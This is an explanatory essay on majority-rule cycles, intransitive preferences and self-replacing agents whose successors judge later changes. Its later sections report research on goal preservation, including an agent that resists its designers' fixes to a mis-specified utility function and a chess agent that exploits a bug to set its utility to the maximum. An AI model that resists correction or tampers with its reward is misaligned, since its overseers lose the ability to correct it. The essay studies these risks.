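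An even number of voters also makes ties possible, so an undefeated policy need not beat every other policy. For example, four voters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) split two to two between the centre (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). A committee at (0.5, 0) that requires a majority for any change would therefore not move directly to the centre, but it would move to (0.25, 0.25) by three votes to one, and then to the centre by the same margin.

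Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that, when exactly one policy is undefeated, the proposer can lead the committee to it from any starting policy through a series of majority votes. The committee then stays there. The proof assumes an even number of voters, at least four, with Euclidean preferences. It also assumes that the undefeated policy lies in the interior of the policy space and is nobody's ideal point, and that no three ideal points lie on a line.

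Requiring more than a simple majority also makes it easier for an undefeated policy to exist. If a proposal needs q = 7 votes out of n = 9, 2q − n is 5, so robust examples exist in up to five dimensions. Saari illustrates this with the two-thirds rule that the Catholic Church adopted for papal elections in 1179. Replacing a pope elected by two-thirds of the cardinals requires winning over about half of his supporters, or a third of all the cardinals. If each of them needs a separate grievance to defect, the number of dimensions required is roughly the number of defectors, which is nearly what the formula gives.

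### Existence is not prediction

The theorem proves that paths exist but doesn't predict that a committee will follow them. Feld and colleagues list what a chair would need for complete control, and note that McKelvey recognised most of it in 1976. The chair has to know every member's preferences, and members have to vote on differences so small that they might not notice them. There can be no limit on how many proposals the chair makes or how much the proposals differ.

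The theorem also requires members to vote sincerely. If they know the whole agenda in advance, and which policies on it beat which, they can vote strategically instead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that the chair then cannot obtain any policy that the existing one *covers*. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and also beats everything B beats.

The order of voting also matters. Anglo-American procedure normally votes on the existing policy last, against whatever has survived the earlier votes, so the chair can obtain only policies that beat the existing one directly. In the three-voter example, this rule would undo the first three votes, since all three voters prefer (−0.25, 1.30) to (−1.00, 2.60).

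Miller observes that real decision-making appears to be quite predictable and stable. One explanation, from Shepsle, is that institutions restrict which proposals can be made. Suppose the committee with ideal points A, B and C may change only one coordinate at a time. The middle values of the members' ideal points are 0.5 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second, and no permitted change beats (0.5, 0). The policy (0.6, 0.06) would beat it by two votes to one, but it isn't permitted because it changes both coordinates. This stability depends partly on how the committee divides up the issues, since rotating the axes changes the outcome.

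The name "chaos theorem" can also mislead. McKelvey's theorem shows that different choices of proposals can lead to very different endpoints. In dynamical systems, chaos usually involves sensitivity to initial conditions, where a fixed rule takes two nearly identical starting states to very different later ones. The theorem does not show this sensitivity. If two committees with the same voters and agenda start from slightly different policies and both approve the first proposal, they hold the same policy from then on and reach the same endpoint.

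### From policies to successors

We can apply the theorem to a self-replacing agent by treating the ideal points as the agent's criteria and the policies as successor designs. A design scores higher on a criterion the nearer it is to that criterion's ideal point, and the agent prefers one design to another if the first scores higher on more than half of the criteria. The nineteen votes then become nineteen approved replacements, and the last successor is far worse than the original agent on all three criteria.

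This translation needs several assumptions:

- There must be a rich, continuous space of designs with at least two dimensions. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) describes McKelvey's result as holding if someone can add suitable intermediate policies. For an agent, these are designs that it must be able to become and work as. The route to (10, 0) passes through designs about as remote as (10, 0) itself, and if some of them are impossible to build or unable to make further replacements, the route fails. When only finitely many designs are available, their top cycle determines what a proposer can reach, and it may be small.

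- The agent must count how many criteria favour a candidate and ignore by how much. Suppose it instead added up the squares of the three distances and preferred the design with the smaller total. It would refuse the first replacement, which raises the total from 5.75 to 10.25. It would have a single favourite, (0.5, 0.29), and no cycles.

- Choice must be strictly step by step. The agent accepts any improvement, however slight, and neither looks ahead to later proposals nor checks the result against the design it started with. A small bonus for the present design would not be enough to stop it. If two criteria each had to gain at least 0.01 in distance, a round of three replacements would still move the agent about 1.47 side lengths instead of 1.5. If each had to gain at least a full side length, however, no replacement could increase the largest of the three distances, because each ideal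 point is only one side length from the others.

- The judge must be fixed. All the replacements use the same three ideal points. If becoming a new design changed the agent's criteria, the mirror lines would move as well, and the proof would no longer guarantee a path to the target.

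## Can a single agent have preferences that cycle like a committee's?

The agent that went from c to d had cyclic preferences because its criteria conflicted, as a committee's members can. An agent's preferences can also cycle because the rates at which it would trade one thing for another are inconsistent. Experimenters have looked for the effects of conflicting criteria in people since the 1950s. Most of what we know about inconsistent exchange rates comes from the theory of consumer demand.

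### Choosing by a majority of criteria

The mathematician Kenneth May wanted to know whether the paradox of majority voting could arise within one person. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, suggested that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes May's experiment. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, who ranked as follows:

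| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The students saw two partners at a time and had to pick one. Seventeen of them chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Someone who picks whichever partner is better on two of the three criteria will make the same choices.

The share of students who cycled, 27%, is close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The stronger evidence is that all 17 cycles went in the predicted direction. Random cycles would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all 17 going the predicted way would be 1 in 131,072. This also counts against the common objection that the students were indifferent and May forced them to choose, since breaking ties at random should have produced some cycles in the other direction. Still, the choices were hypothetical, and the other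 45 students gave answers that fit a ranking.

Other early tests found less evidence of cycling. Andreas Papandreou presented one at the same conference as May. According to Moscati, at most 101 of Papandreou's 810 cases contradicted a probabilistic version of transitivity. But each case involved different mixtures of the same two activities, such as three basketball tickets and one concert ticket, two of each, or one and three. These mixtures lie on a single line, like the designs from cautious to bold, so a person with a favourite mixture has no reason to cycle.

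The sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare 13 crimes in pairs by seriousness, and repeated the test two months later. Only three students avoided cycles, but more than 90% of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second. Rose attributed these cycles to carelessness. A careless approval could still change a self-replacing agent, because the replacement takes effect at once, but a proposer could not plan a sequence of successors that depended on it.

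### Ignoring small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that recur. He started from a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. For example, an employer cares most about intelligence, but because the tests are unreliable, he hires the more experienced applicant when IQ scores differ by 3 points or less. Suppose x has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, y has 122 and four years, and z has 124 and two years. The employer prefers x to y and y to z on experience, but z to x on intelligence.

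Tversky's first experiment used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky picked the eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates whose preliminary choices fitted his rule. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weekly sessions.

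Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their choices followed a ranking. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he doubted it but wasn't sure.

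In the second experiment, undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and tailored the applicants' scores to the size of difference each participant seemed to ignore. Their choices formed a cycle in 30.7% of triples. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the semiorder model 30.2%. No participant had noticed a cycle, and some emphatically denied that there could be any.

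Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiments show that repeatable cycles can occur, but not how common they are. Their frequency also depends on the alternatives. When he gave 36 other students three sets of gambles, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original set, 6 when the probabilities were farther apart, and 8 when the payoffs were closer together. The designer of an agent's candidate successors could likewise encourage cycles by adjusting how much the candidates differ.

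The statistical evidence is also open to dispute. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Also, if a person's ranking varies from week to week between the three rankings in Condorcet's example, their majority choices will form the same cycle as the committee's, even though none of those rankings is cyclic.

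We can check this explanation against the participant with the five-gamble cycle. Any single ranking agrees with at most four of the five comparisons, so if the participant switches between rankings, the five percentages should add up to no more than 400. They add up to 410, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess is too small to show whether the explanation fails. Either way, a proposer who can repeat offers could lead the agent round the cycle.

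Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, later tested choices between lotteries designed around a paradox in which "more likely to pay more" forms a cycle. For example, if one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7, then the first has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. They found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choice over such lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive preferences.

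Tversky also proved a theorem that makes such cycles less surprising. Suppose an agent compares two designs criterion by criterion, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. If the advantages are proportional to the differences, the agent is in effect giving each design a total score, so its preferences can't cycle. Tversky showed that with three or more criteria, any other smooth conversion produces a cycle among some set of designs.

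May's partners provide an example. If first place is worth 2 points, second 1 and third 0, x is 1 point ahead of y on intelligence, 1 ahead on wealth and 2 behind on beauty. If the agent weighs each difference in proportion to its size, x and y tie. If the weight grows with the square root of the difference, x wins by 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59, and likewise y beats z and z beats x. If it grows with the square, x loses by 2 and the cycle runs the other way. The agent in McKelvey's setting ignored the size of differences, but an agent that gives large differences less or more than proportional weight can also have cycles. The theorem does not establish how far those cycles extend.

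### Two prices for an apple

Grace considers an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will therefore sell an apple for $1 and buy one for $2. If it starts with four apples and no money, it can sell all four for $4 and buy two back, which leaves it with two apples. It can also get richer by buying apples at $1 and selling them at $2.

These trades can take the agent to any combination of apples and dollars. Buying an apple at $1 changes its holdings of apples and dollars by (+1, −1), and buying one at $2 changes them by (+1, −2). Neither change is a multiple of the other, so together they span the plane. To gain A apples and D dollars, the agent makes 2A + D purchases at $1 and −(A + D) purchases at $2, where a negative number means sales. Grace concludes that the agent is implicitly indifferent between all these combinations.

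The problem spreads to more goods, even if the agent's other preferences make sense. If it values a loaf of bread at $2, then the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction.

Grace uses the example to question a common argument for coherence. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for an improvement, accept two more improvements for free, and end up where it began, a penny poorer. The usual conclusion is that the agent should become coherent. But by the agent's own comparisons, losing the penny is also equivalent to a series of improvements, and Grace asks why it should act on one description and ignore the other. An agent that can place any value on anything can judge becoming less coherent to be an improvement just as well as becoming more coherent, so its preferences do not favour coherence.

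She finds the result puzzling because slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they're indifferent between everything, and because people seem to her to become more coherent over time.

Part of the explanation may be that the argument draws conclusions about what the agent values from what it can reach by trading. A chain of acceptable trades leads from four apples to two, but the agent might well take four if offered a direct choice. The chain proves equal value only if indifference is transitive, and this agent's is not. So the argument shows that a proposer could lead the agent to a less coherent successor, but not that the agent would approve that successor in a direct comparison. Grace could reply that direct comparisons have no special authority over chains, and that the usual case for reform also relies on giving some comparisons more authority than others.

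Grace also suspects that incoherence might stay within a restricted region. Whether it does depends on the region's shape. Suppose an apple is normally worth $1, so the total worth of the agent's holdings is its apples plus its dollars, but the agent accepts a $2 price for trades that begin and end with a total worth between $10 and $20. It can drift anywhere within that range, but no trade it accepts takes it outside, because the $1 trades keep its total worth constant and the $2 trades must end within the range. It still ranks holdings worth $21 above everything in the range and holdings worth $9 below. This is the continuous counterpart of a cycle confined to one layer of a finite list.

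Now suppose the agent accepts the $2 price only while it has three apples or fewer. An agent with 100 apples can still sell 97 of them at $1, trade back and forth at the two prices until it has any given sum of money, and then buy apples again at $1. Even this limited exception makes the agent's preferences incoherent everywhere, because every indifference curve passes through the region with two prices.

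The same test applies to reform. If an agent with holdings worth $15 would give up $50 to avoid becoming less coherent, the less coherent design lies well outside the $10–20 range, so the agent still has a definite preference against it. Grace's conclusion holds only if the agent's trade-offs connect both kinds of reform to the range where its prices conflict.

The example also has a difficulty, because at a price of $1.50 the agent would prefer the money to the apple and the apple to the money. An agent that gives one answer to each comparison cannot do both in the same circumstances. Three goods avoid this contradiction. Suppose the agent values an apple at one loaf, a loaf at $2 and an apple at $1. Each pair now has a single rate, but the agent can swap an apple for a loaf, the loaf for $2 and the $2 for two apples. In financial markets, this is called triangular arbitrage. Jiang, Lim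 and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, note that if every pair of goods can be exchanged, one list of prices accounts for all the rates if and only if no triangle of trades produces a gain or loss.

### Rates that agree at every point but not overall

An agent can have consistent exchange rates at each moment and still trade in a cycle, because its rates may change with what it has. Suppose an agent always values a loaf at $2, but values an apple at $1 plus $1 for each loaf it has at the time. At any moment it has one price for each good. The table shows four trades, each 25 cents better for the agent than its indifference price.

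| Trade | Value to agent | Price | Apples | Loaves | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 | 1 | 10.00 |
| Buys an apple | $2 | $1.75 | 1 | 1 | 8.25 |
| Sells the loaf | $2 | $2.25 | 1 | 0 | 10.50 |
| Sells the apple | $1 | $1.25 | 0 | 0 | 11.75 |
| Buys a loaf | $2 | $1.75 | 0 | 1 | 10.00 |

The agent gains by its own standards at every step and ends where it began. If it starts with two loaves and trades two of everything, with the same margin on each item, it ends with its two loaves and $2 less. Requiring each trade to bring a fixed gain per item therefore doesn't protect the agent, because the proposer can use larger loops.

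This happens because loaves make apples more valuable to this agent, but not vice versa. If each apple also added $1 to the value of a loaf, the agent would have the utility function dollars + apples + 2 × loaves + apples × loaves, and a cycle of four trades at indifference prices would leave it with the goods and money it started with.

In economics, the integrability problem is the general question of when a utility function could have generated a consumer's choices. Moscati explains that such a function requires symmetry in how the demand for each good responds to the price of another. In *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, Hurwicz and Richter (1979) showed that this symmetry is equivalent to the absence of *Ville cycles*, in which prices and income change smoothly and return to their starting values while the consumer's real income rises throughout. The table shows the same phenomenon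 in a few discrete trades.

A consumer with cyclic preferences may have no point at which to stop trading. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) starts from a consumer's subjective exchange rates and uses differential equations to model the search for such a point. It proves that the consumer can find one if and only if their behaviour is consistent with maximising utility. For an agent that replaces itself, the equivalent would be a self-approving design.

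Such cycles cannot arise with two goods and one exchange rate at each point. Suppose an agent has only apples and dollars, always wants more of both, and has a price for an apple that varies smoothly with its holdings. Exactly one indifference curve then passes through each combination of apples and dollars, so no two curves cross. Trades the agent is indifferent to keep it on its curve, and every small trade it strictly prefers takes it to a higher one, so it can never return to its starting point through improvements. Grace's two-good agent could return only because it had two prices at the same point, which made its curves cross.

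With three goods, the directions in which an agent is indifferent form a plane at each point, so the agent can move in a loop instead of retracing its steps. Two theorems from outside economics show where such loops can lead.

Constantin Carathéodory published his theorem in 1909, in work on thermodynamics. It assumes that the exchange rates vary smoothly and that at least one good has some value at every point. If every point has other points arbitrarily close to it that the agent cannot reach by indifferent moves, then a utility function fits the rates, at least in a small region around each point. So if no utility function fits the rates even locally, there is some point from which the agent can reach every sufficiently close point by indifferent moves.

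Wei-Liang Chow's 1939 theorem covers longer journeys, assuming a connected space in which the permitted directions vary smoothly from point to point and the agent can follow each one forwards or backwards. The agent can then make a loop by moving a little in one direction, a little in another, back along the first and back along the second. This loop may leave it displaced in a direction that was not permitted at the start, just as trading apples and loaves changed the amount of money. If the permitted directions, together with those produced by loops and by loops made from loops, include every direction at every point, the agent can reach any point from any other.

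The apple-and-loaf agent meets this condition everywhere, because the asymmetry between its prices is always $1. If an agent's rates conflict only in some region, the condition fails elsewhere, and what the agent can reach depends on which indifference surfaces pass through that region.

For an agent that redesigns itself, the goods could be three features of a design, such as speed, memory and reliability. The agent still judges by a fixed rule, although the value that rule gives each feature depends on the agent's present design. McKelvey's route to a remote policy needed large jumps, whereas these loops work with small, gradual changes. But smaller loops are much less efficient. A loop a tenth as wide changes the amount of money by only a hundredth as much, so even a slight cost per trade can make it useless to the proposer.

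### Measuring how cyclic an agent is

In demand theory, the size of the asymmetry measures how far a consumer is from coherence. *Approximately rational consumer demand and ville cycles* (1992) relates this size to how fast real income can rise around a cycle and to the distance between the consumer's behaviour and the nearest behaviour that a utility function could produce.

Jiang and colleagues offer a measure of cycling for finite lists, where each comparison has a strength as well as a direction. Suppose an agent prefers a to b by 3, b to c by 2, and c to a by 1. If these strengths were differences between scores for the three designs, they would sum to zero around the loop, but they sum to 6. Jiang and colleagues adapt the Hodge decomposition from geometry to split each strength into a part that comes from scores and a part that circulates. With three designs, the circulating part of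 each comparison is a third of the total around the loop, and the part that comes from scores is the remainder.

| Comparison | Strength | Ranking part | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b over c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c over a | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ranking part puts a above both b and c by 1, and ties b with c. Each design's score is the average of its margins, including a margin of zero against itself, which gives ⅔ for a and −⅓ each for b and c. No other set of scores fits the original strengths more closely, as measured by the sum of squared errors. The squared strengths add up to 14, and the circulating part accounts for 12 of that, so about 86% of this agent's preferences are cyclic by this measure. Anyone who can obtain graded comparisons from a system, including a language model, can calculate this percentage for it.

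When some comparisons are missing, the circulating part can have two components: inconsistencies within triangles, and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with food. People may have no consistent ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistency is then mostly local, within each group, and the ranking between the groups is still reliable.

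The method also works for exchange rates if we take logarithms, which turns multiplying rates into adding strengths. In the earlier example, an apple traded for a loaf, a loaf for $2, and $1 for an apple, so each round of trades doubled the number of apples. Spreading this factor of two equally over the three rates gives the closest consistent prices, about $1.26 for an apple and $1.59 for a loaf.

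An agent's preferences can have a large circulating part without making the agent cycle. If it prefers a to b by 3, b to c by 3, and a to c by 1, the circulating part is 5/3 on each pair, but the agent still settles on a because pairwise approval depends only on the direction of each preference.

The strength of a preference matters when replacement has a downside that a candidate must outweigh. Suppose a candidate must win by more than 1. The agent from the table will then refuse to leave a for c, so a becomes a self-approving successor. If all three strengths were 2, the same requirement would change nothing. A cycle with a ranking part has a weakest preference, and even a small downside to replacement can break the cycle there.

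After measuring the cycle, the agent can still remove it in different ways, with different results. Discarding the circulating part leaves a first and b and c tied, whereas reversing the weakest preference gives the ranking a, b, c. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav ignores the strengths of preferences and looks for the rankings that require the fewest added or deleted preferences. A three-member cycle has three such rankings, because reversing any one comparison is enough to remove the cycle. Across all possible preference graphs, including those with missing or contradictory comparisons, niplav calculated that the average number of equally close rankings rises from 1.9 for two options to 9.4 for four.

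## What changes when each successor becomes the judge of the next?

McKelvey's committee has the same members from the first vote to the nineteenth. But if an agent approves a successor with different values, that successor judges the next proposal and may refuse what the original agent wanted most. Grace compares conflicted agents to a company that wastes effort introducing and scrapping policies as it cycles through three chief executives with different views about everything.

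### Two ways to judge a candidate

A fixed judge uses one preference relation, ≻, throughout. When each successor judges the next, every design x has its own relation, ≻ₓ, and the agent moves from x to y exactly when y ≻ₓ x. The fixed judge is the special case in which every successor inherits the original agent's preferences.

A fixed judge that would move from x to y would never move from y to x. With a changing judge, x decides whether to move to y, and y decides whether to move back, so both moves may be approved, or neither. The arrows between designs therefore need not form a tournament or have a single top cycle that the agent can reach from every design. Several groups of designs may each be impossible to leave once entered, so the agent's starting design can matter a great deal.

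The process is also no longer guaranteed to end when every design has a coherent ranking. Suppose each of three designs judges by one of the rankings held by Condorcet's three voters: c b a, b a c and a c b.

| Ranking held by a | Ranking held by b | Ranking held by c | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c b | b a c | c b a | Each design prefers itself, so nothing changes |
| b a c | c b a | a c b | a becomes b, b becomes c, c becomes a, and so on |
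| c b a | a c b | b a c | Each design ranks itself last and accepts any candidate |

The same three rankings appear in every row. Only their distribution among the designs differs.

The two models also stop for different reasons. With a fixed judge and a top cycle of three or more designs, nothing inside the process ends it. If the agent stays as b, something outside the process must have stopped it. Perhaps nobody proposed c, replacement began to take too many resources, or time ran out. With a changing judge, the process ends as soon as the agent becomes a self-approving successor, even if earlier designs would have rejected that successor or the original agent ranks it last.

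If there are finitely many designs and each has a fixed positive chance of being proposed at each step, the agent is certain to stop replacing itself eventually, as long as it can always reach a self-approving design. But such designs might not exist. If coin tosses decided whether each of ten designs preferred each of the others to itself, the chance that at least one would be self-approving would be only about 2%. Lock-in is likely only if designs have some systematic reason to prefer themselves.

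### Why a utility maximiser keeps its goals

A utility maximiser has a reason to reject successors with different goals. Suppose an agent with utility function u compares staying as it is with letting a candidate take over. A candidate that maximises a different function, v, will sometimes choose outcomes that are worse according to u. It can't do better by u than an equally capable maximiser of u, so the agent has no reason to accept it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, treats this protection of goals as one of several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

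The qualification "equally capable" matters. A slow maximiser of u will approve a faster one, so its goals may be stable long before its design is. It may also accept a change of goals if the successor is capable enough. If it expects to achieve 10 units of u as it is, and a far more capable candidate with slightly different goals would achieve 15, it will approve the candidate unless a better option is available. The new design then judges the next such trade-off by its own goals. A series of these trade-offs could take the goals a long way from u, even if every design in the series was coherent.

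Everitt and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the agent can make any modification at any time. In their model, the agent chooses an action at each step, along with the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They measure its performance by its original utility function, u₁, and compare three ways it could value the future.

| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects future actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
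|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its future policy | Wants to make its goals easier |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because it will then count every future position as perfect. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, its total value becomes 1/(1 − γ), which no other course of action can exceed.

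The ignorant agent expects to keep choosing the same moves whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to changing itself. Everitt and colleagues let it break ties either way, so it might make a change by accident. It would be safe under the replacement procedure, where a tie leaves the present design in place.

The realistic agent predicts that its modified self would no longer care about winning and would therefore win fewer games. It judges that outcome by its present goal, so it refuses the modification. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by u₁. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse by u₁ after some observation, it has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability.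 An optimal agent therefore won't choose it. The guarantee covers only the situations that matter, which are those the agent's own actions can lead to.

Bill Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The later theorem covers all optimal policies, including those under which the agent modifies itself when it is indifferent. It doesn't require the designer to punish self-modification, so the agent can still make changes such as speeding up its code.

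The result depends on the agent predicting a modification's effects and judging them by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification does, and that nobody else can change the agent. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won, since this would change the agent's evidence but not its utility function.

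Goal preservation protects bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers specify u₁ incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning.

An agent's ceasing to replace itself isn't evidence that it has preserved its goals, either. The hedonistic chess agent also ends as a self-approving successor, because once its utility function always returns 1, no further change can raise its utility.

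### Pressure to become a utility maximiser

Stuart Armstrong describes it as "almost a theorem" that an expected utility maximiser is stable under self-modification. *Closest stable alternative preferences* lists several caveats. Other agents must care only about the maximiser's decisions, not its internal structure, and it must not face social pressure to become something else. Its own limitations must not affect its motivations. There must also be no interference from problems with trusting its own reasoning or from acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other).

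The condition about other agents is easy to violate. Suppose an agent would rather pay a blackmailer than suffer the threatened harm. It might achieve its goals better by becoming an agent that hates giving in, if potential blackmailers could see the change and would leave it alone. A comment below Armstrong's post adds that an agent unsure whether a modification will work as planned could accept some risk of changing its preferences if the expected benefit is large enough.

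Armstrong thinks the case is somewhat stronger in the other direction, that an agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is under pressure to become something that behaves like one. He assumes two of the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, completeness and continuity. An agent that violates either of the other two, transitivity and independence, can then lose resources for no gain. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third.

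He expects the pressure to increase with how often the agent faces such losses. An agent that makes a single decision is under no pressure, whereas one that makes trillions of related decisions is under a lot. In Grace's apple example, an incoherent agent could just as well favour becoming less coherent. This is an objection to his argument if the agent itself has to approve the reform.

The pressure can also come from outside the agent. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original membership offered. Even if the assistant never notices, its makers and users have a reason to repair it, and more coherent competitors may displace it.

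The coherent preferences the agent ends up with depend on how it reforms. One of Armstrong's idealised models is an "unlosing" agent, which keeps a record of past decisions and departs from its preferences when following them would make it lose out. A simple version for our three-design cycle refuses any replacement that would complete a cycle in the record. Suppose it starts as a. If b comes up and then c, it accepts both, then refuses to go back to a. If c comes up first, it refuses c, accepts b, and then refuses c again. The order of the first two proposals determines whether the agent acquires the coherent ranking c > b > a or b > a > c.

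In Armstrong's other model, the agent makes a single "ultra choice" among all possible decision procedures, judging each by its expected consequences. This avoids a long series of choices that could conflict. But if the agent's preferences among the consequences form a cycle, no procedure is best, and the agent needs another way to choose.

Real agents can't remember everything or survey every procedure, so Armstrong expects the outcome to depend on their preferences about how to reform. Limits on memory, computing power and planning time could each lead to different stable preferences. He reports that satisficers, which look for an option that is good enough, could turn into agents with vastly different behaviour. An agent that nearly maximises u might become a true maximiser of some other utility function. He presents the post as a research proposal and does not prove these claims.

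### Locking in one design of a cycle

The three-design cycle shows how an incoherent agent can end up with a coherent successor. As before, b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. The agent starts as a and is always offered the next design in the cycle, which it accepts. With probability q, each offer is a coherent version of that design, which works the same way but prefers itself to everything else, so the process stops there. We assume the agent values a coherent version exactly as much as an ordinary one.

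The first offer is b, so the agent stops there with probability q. It passes b and stops at c with probability (1 − q)q, and passes both and stops at a with probability (1 − q)²q. If none of the three offers was coherent, the agent is an ordinary a again and the same chances apply. The chances of ending at b, c and a are therefore in the ratio 1 : (1 − q) : (1 − q)².

| q | Ends as b | Ends as c | Ends as a | Average number of replacements |
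|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 100 |

When coherent versions are common, the agent usually stops near its starting point. When they are rare, it goes round the cycle so many times that it is almost equally likely to end with any of the three sets of goals, even if nobody intends this.

The draw is fair only because q is the same for all three designs. If half the offers of c are coherent, but only a tenth of the offers of each of a and b, the agent ends as c about 76% of the time. This happens because c is the easiest to make coherent, even though the agent's preferences among the three designs are the same as before.

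An agenda setter who controls which offers are coherent can get any of the three endpoints. To get b, the setter offers a coherent b immediately. To get c, the setter offers an ordinary b and then a coherent c. To get a, the setter has to offer an ordinary b, then an ordinary c, and then a coherent a, because the agent has no reason to swap an ordinary a for a coherent one.

With a fixed judge, the setter would have to make the last proposal to keep the agent at the chosen design. Here, anyone who makes the first coherent offer settles the matter, and later proposers can't undo it. (Whether the locked-in goals were ever the agent's own is a separate question.)

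The agent might resist if it looked further ahead. As a, it prefers b to its current self but prefers its current self to c. An ordinary b will go on to accept c, but a coherent b won't. So if the agent cares where its successors end up, it has a reason to refuse an ordinary b and wait for a coherent one.

### Constitutions that survive their own rules

Organisations face a similar problem when their current decision-makers choose future decision-makers or the rules they will use. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) ask which voting rules a society would keep if it could use those same rules to change them. The rules they consider differ only in s, the number of votes needed for a change. A rule is *self-stable* if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s voters prefer the alternative.

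California had an unstable arrangement until 2000. School bonds needed the support of two-thirds of those voting, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, a proposition to lower it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

Barbera and Jackson prove that in some societies no rule is self-stable if it governs its own amendment. If the constitution may specify a separate rule for amendments, a self-stable constitution always exists. However, the familiar combination of half the votes for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments is not self-stable in some societies. The model doesn't describe how a society reaches a stable constitution, or which one it reaches if there are several.

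With a single judge, the problem mostly disappears, because self-stability is just self-approval. But the separate amendment rule is still useful for an agent that decides by several criteria. Take the agent with the criteria c d a b, a b c d and b c d a, which went from c to d by following two of the three criteria at each step. Suppose it still decides everyday matters this way but replaces itself only if all three criteria agree. It will then become c if it starts as d, and otherwise it will never change. The stricter rule prevents the slide from c to d, but it also makes a, b and c all permanent.

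### Clubs that choose their next members

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) does model the path. Potential members have a fixed order of seniority, so a club of size 13 consists of the first 13. In each period, the current members decide by majority how large the club will be in the next, taking into account what the new members will then decide. The main assumption, *increasing differences*, is that a less senior member gains more, or loses less, from a larger club than a more senior one does. Roberts's example is the eastward expansion of the European Union, where countries further east would join later and have more reason to want further expansion.

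Roberts proves that the club then never cycles. It either only grows or only shrinks, and it reaches a steady size in finite time. The current member of middle seniority in effect makes each decision, but who that is changes with the club's size.

Some steady sizes are what the middle member wants, while others persist only because any change would lead to further changes. Suppose the middle member of a club of 13 would prefer 12, but a club of 12 would go on to choose 10 and stay there. If this member's loss is the square of the distance from 12, staying at 13 brings a loss of 1 in every period, while cutting the club to 12 brings no loss at first and a loss of 4 in every later period. The member keeps the club at 13 if the next period matters at least a quarter as much as the present one.

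A club's starting size can determine its final size. Roberts calls a steady size an attractor if clubs of nearby sizes tend to move towards it, and a repeller if they tend to move away. Two clubs that start at almost the same size, but on either side of a repeller, may end up with very different sizes.

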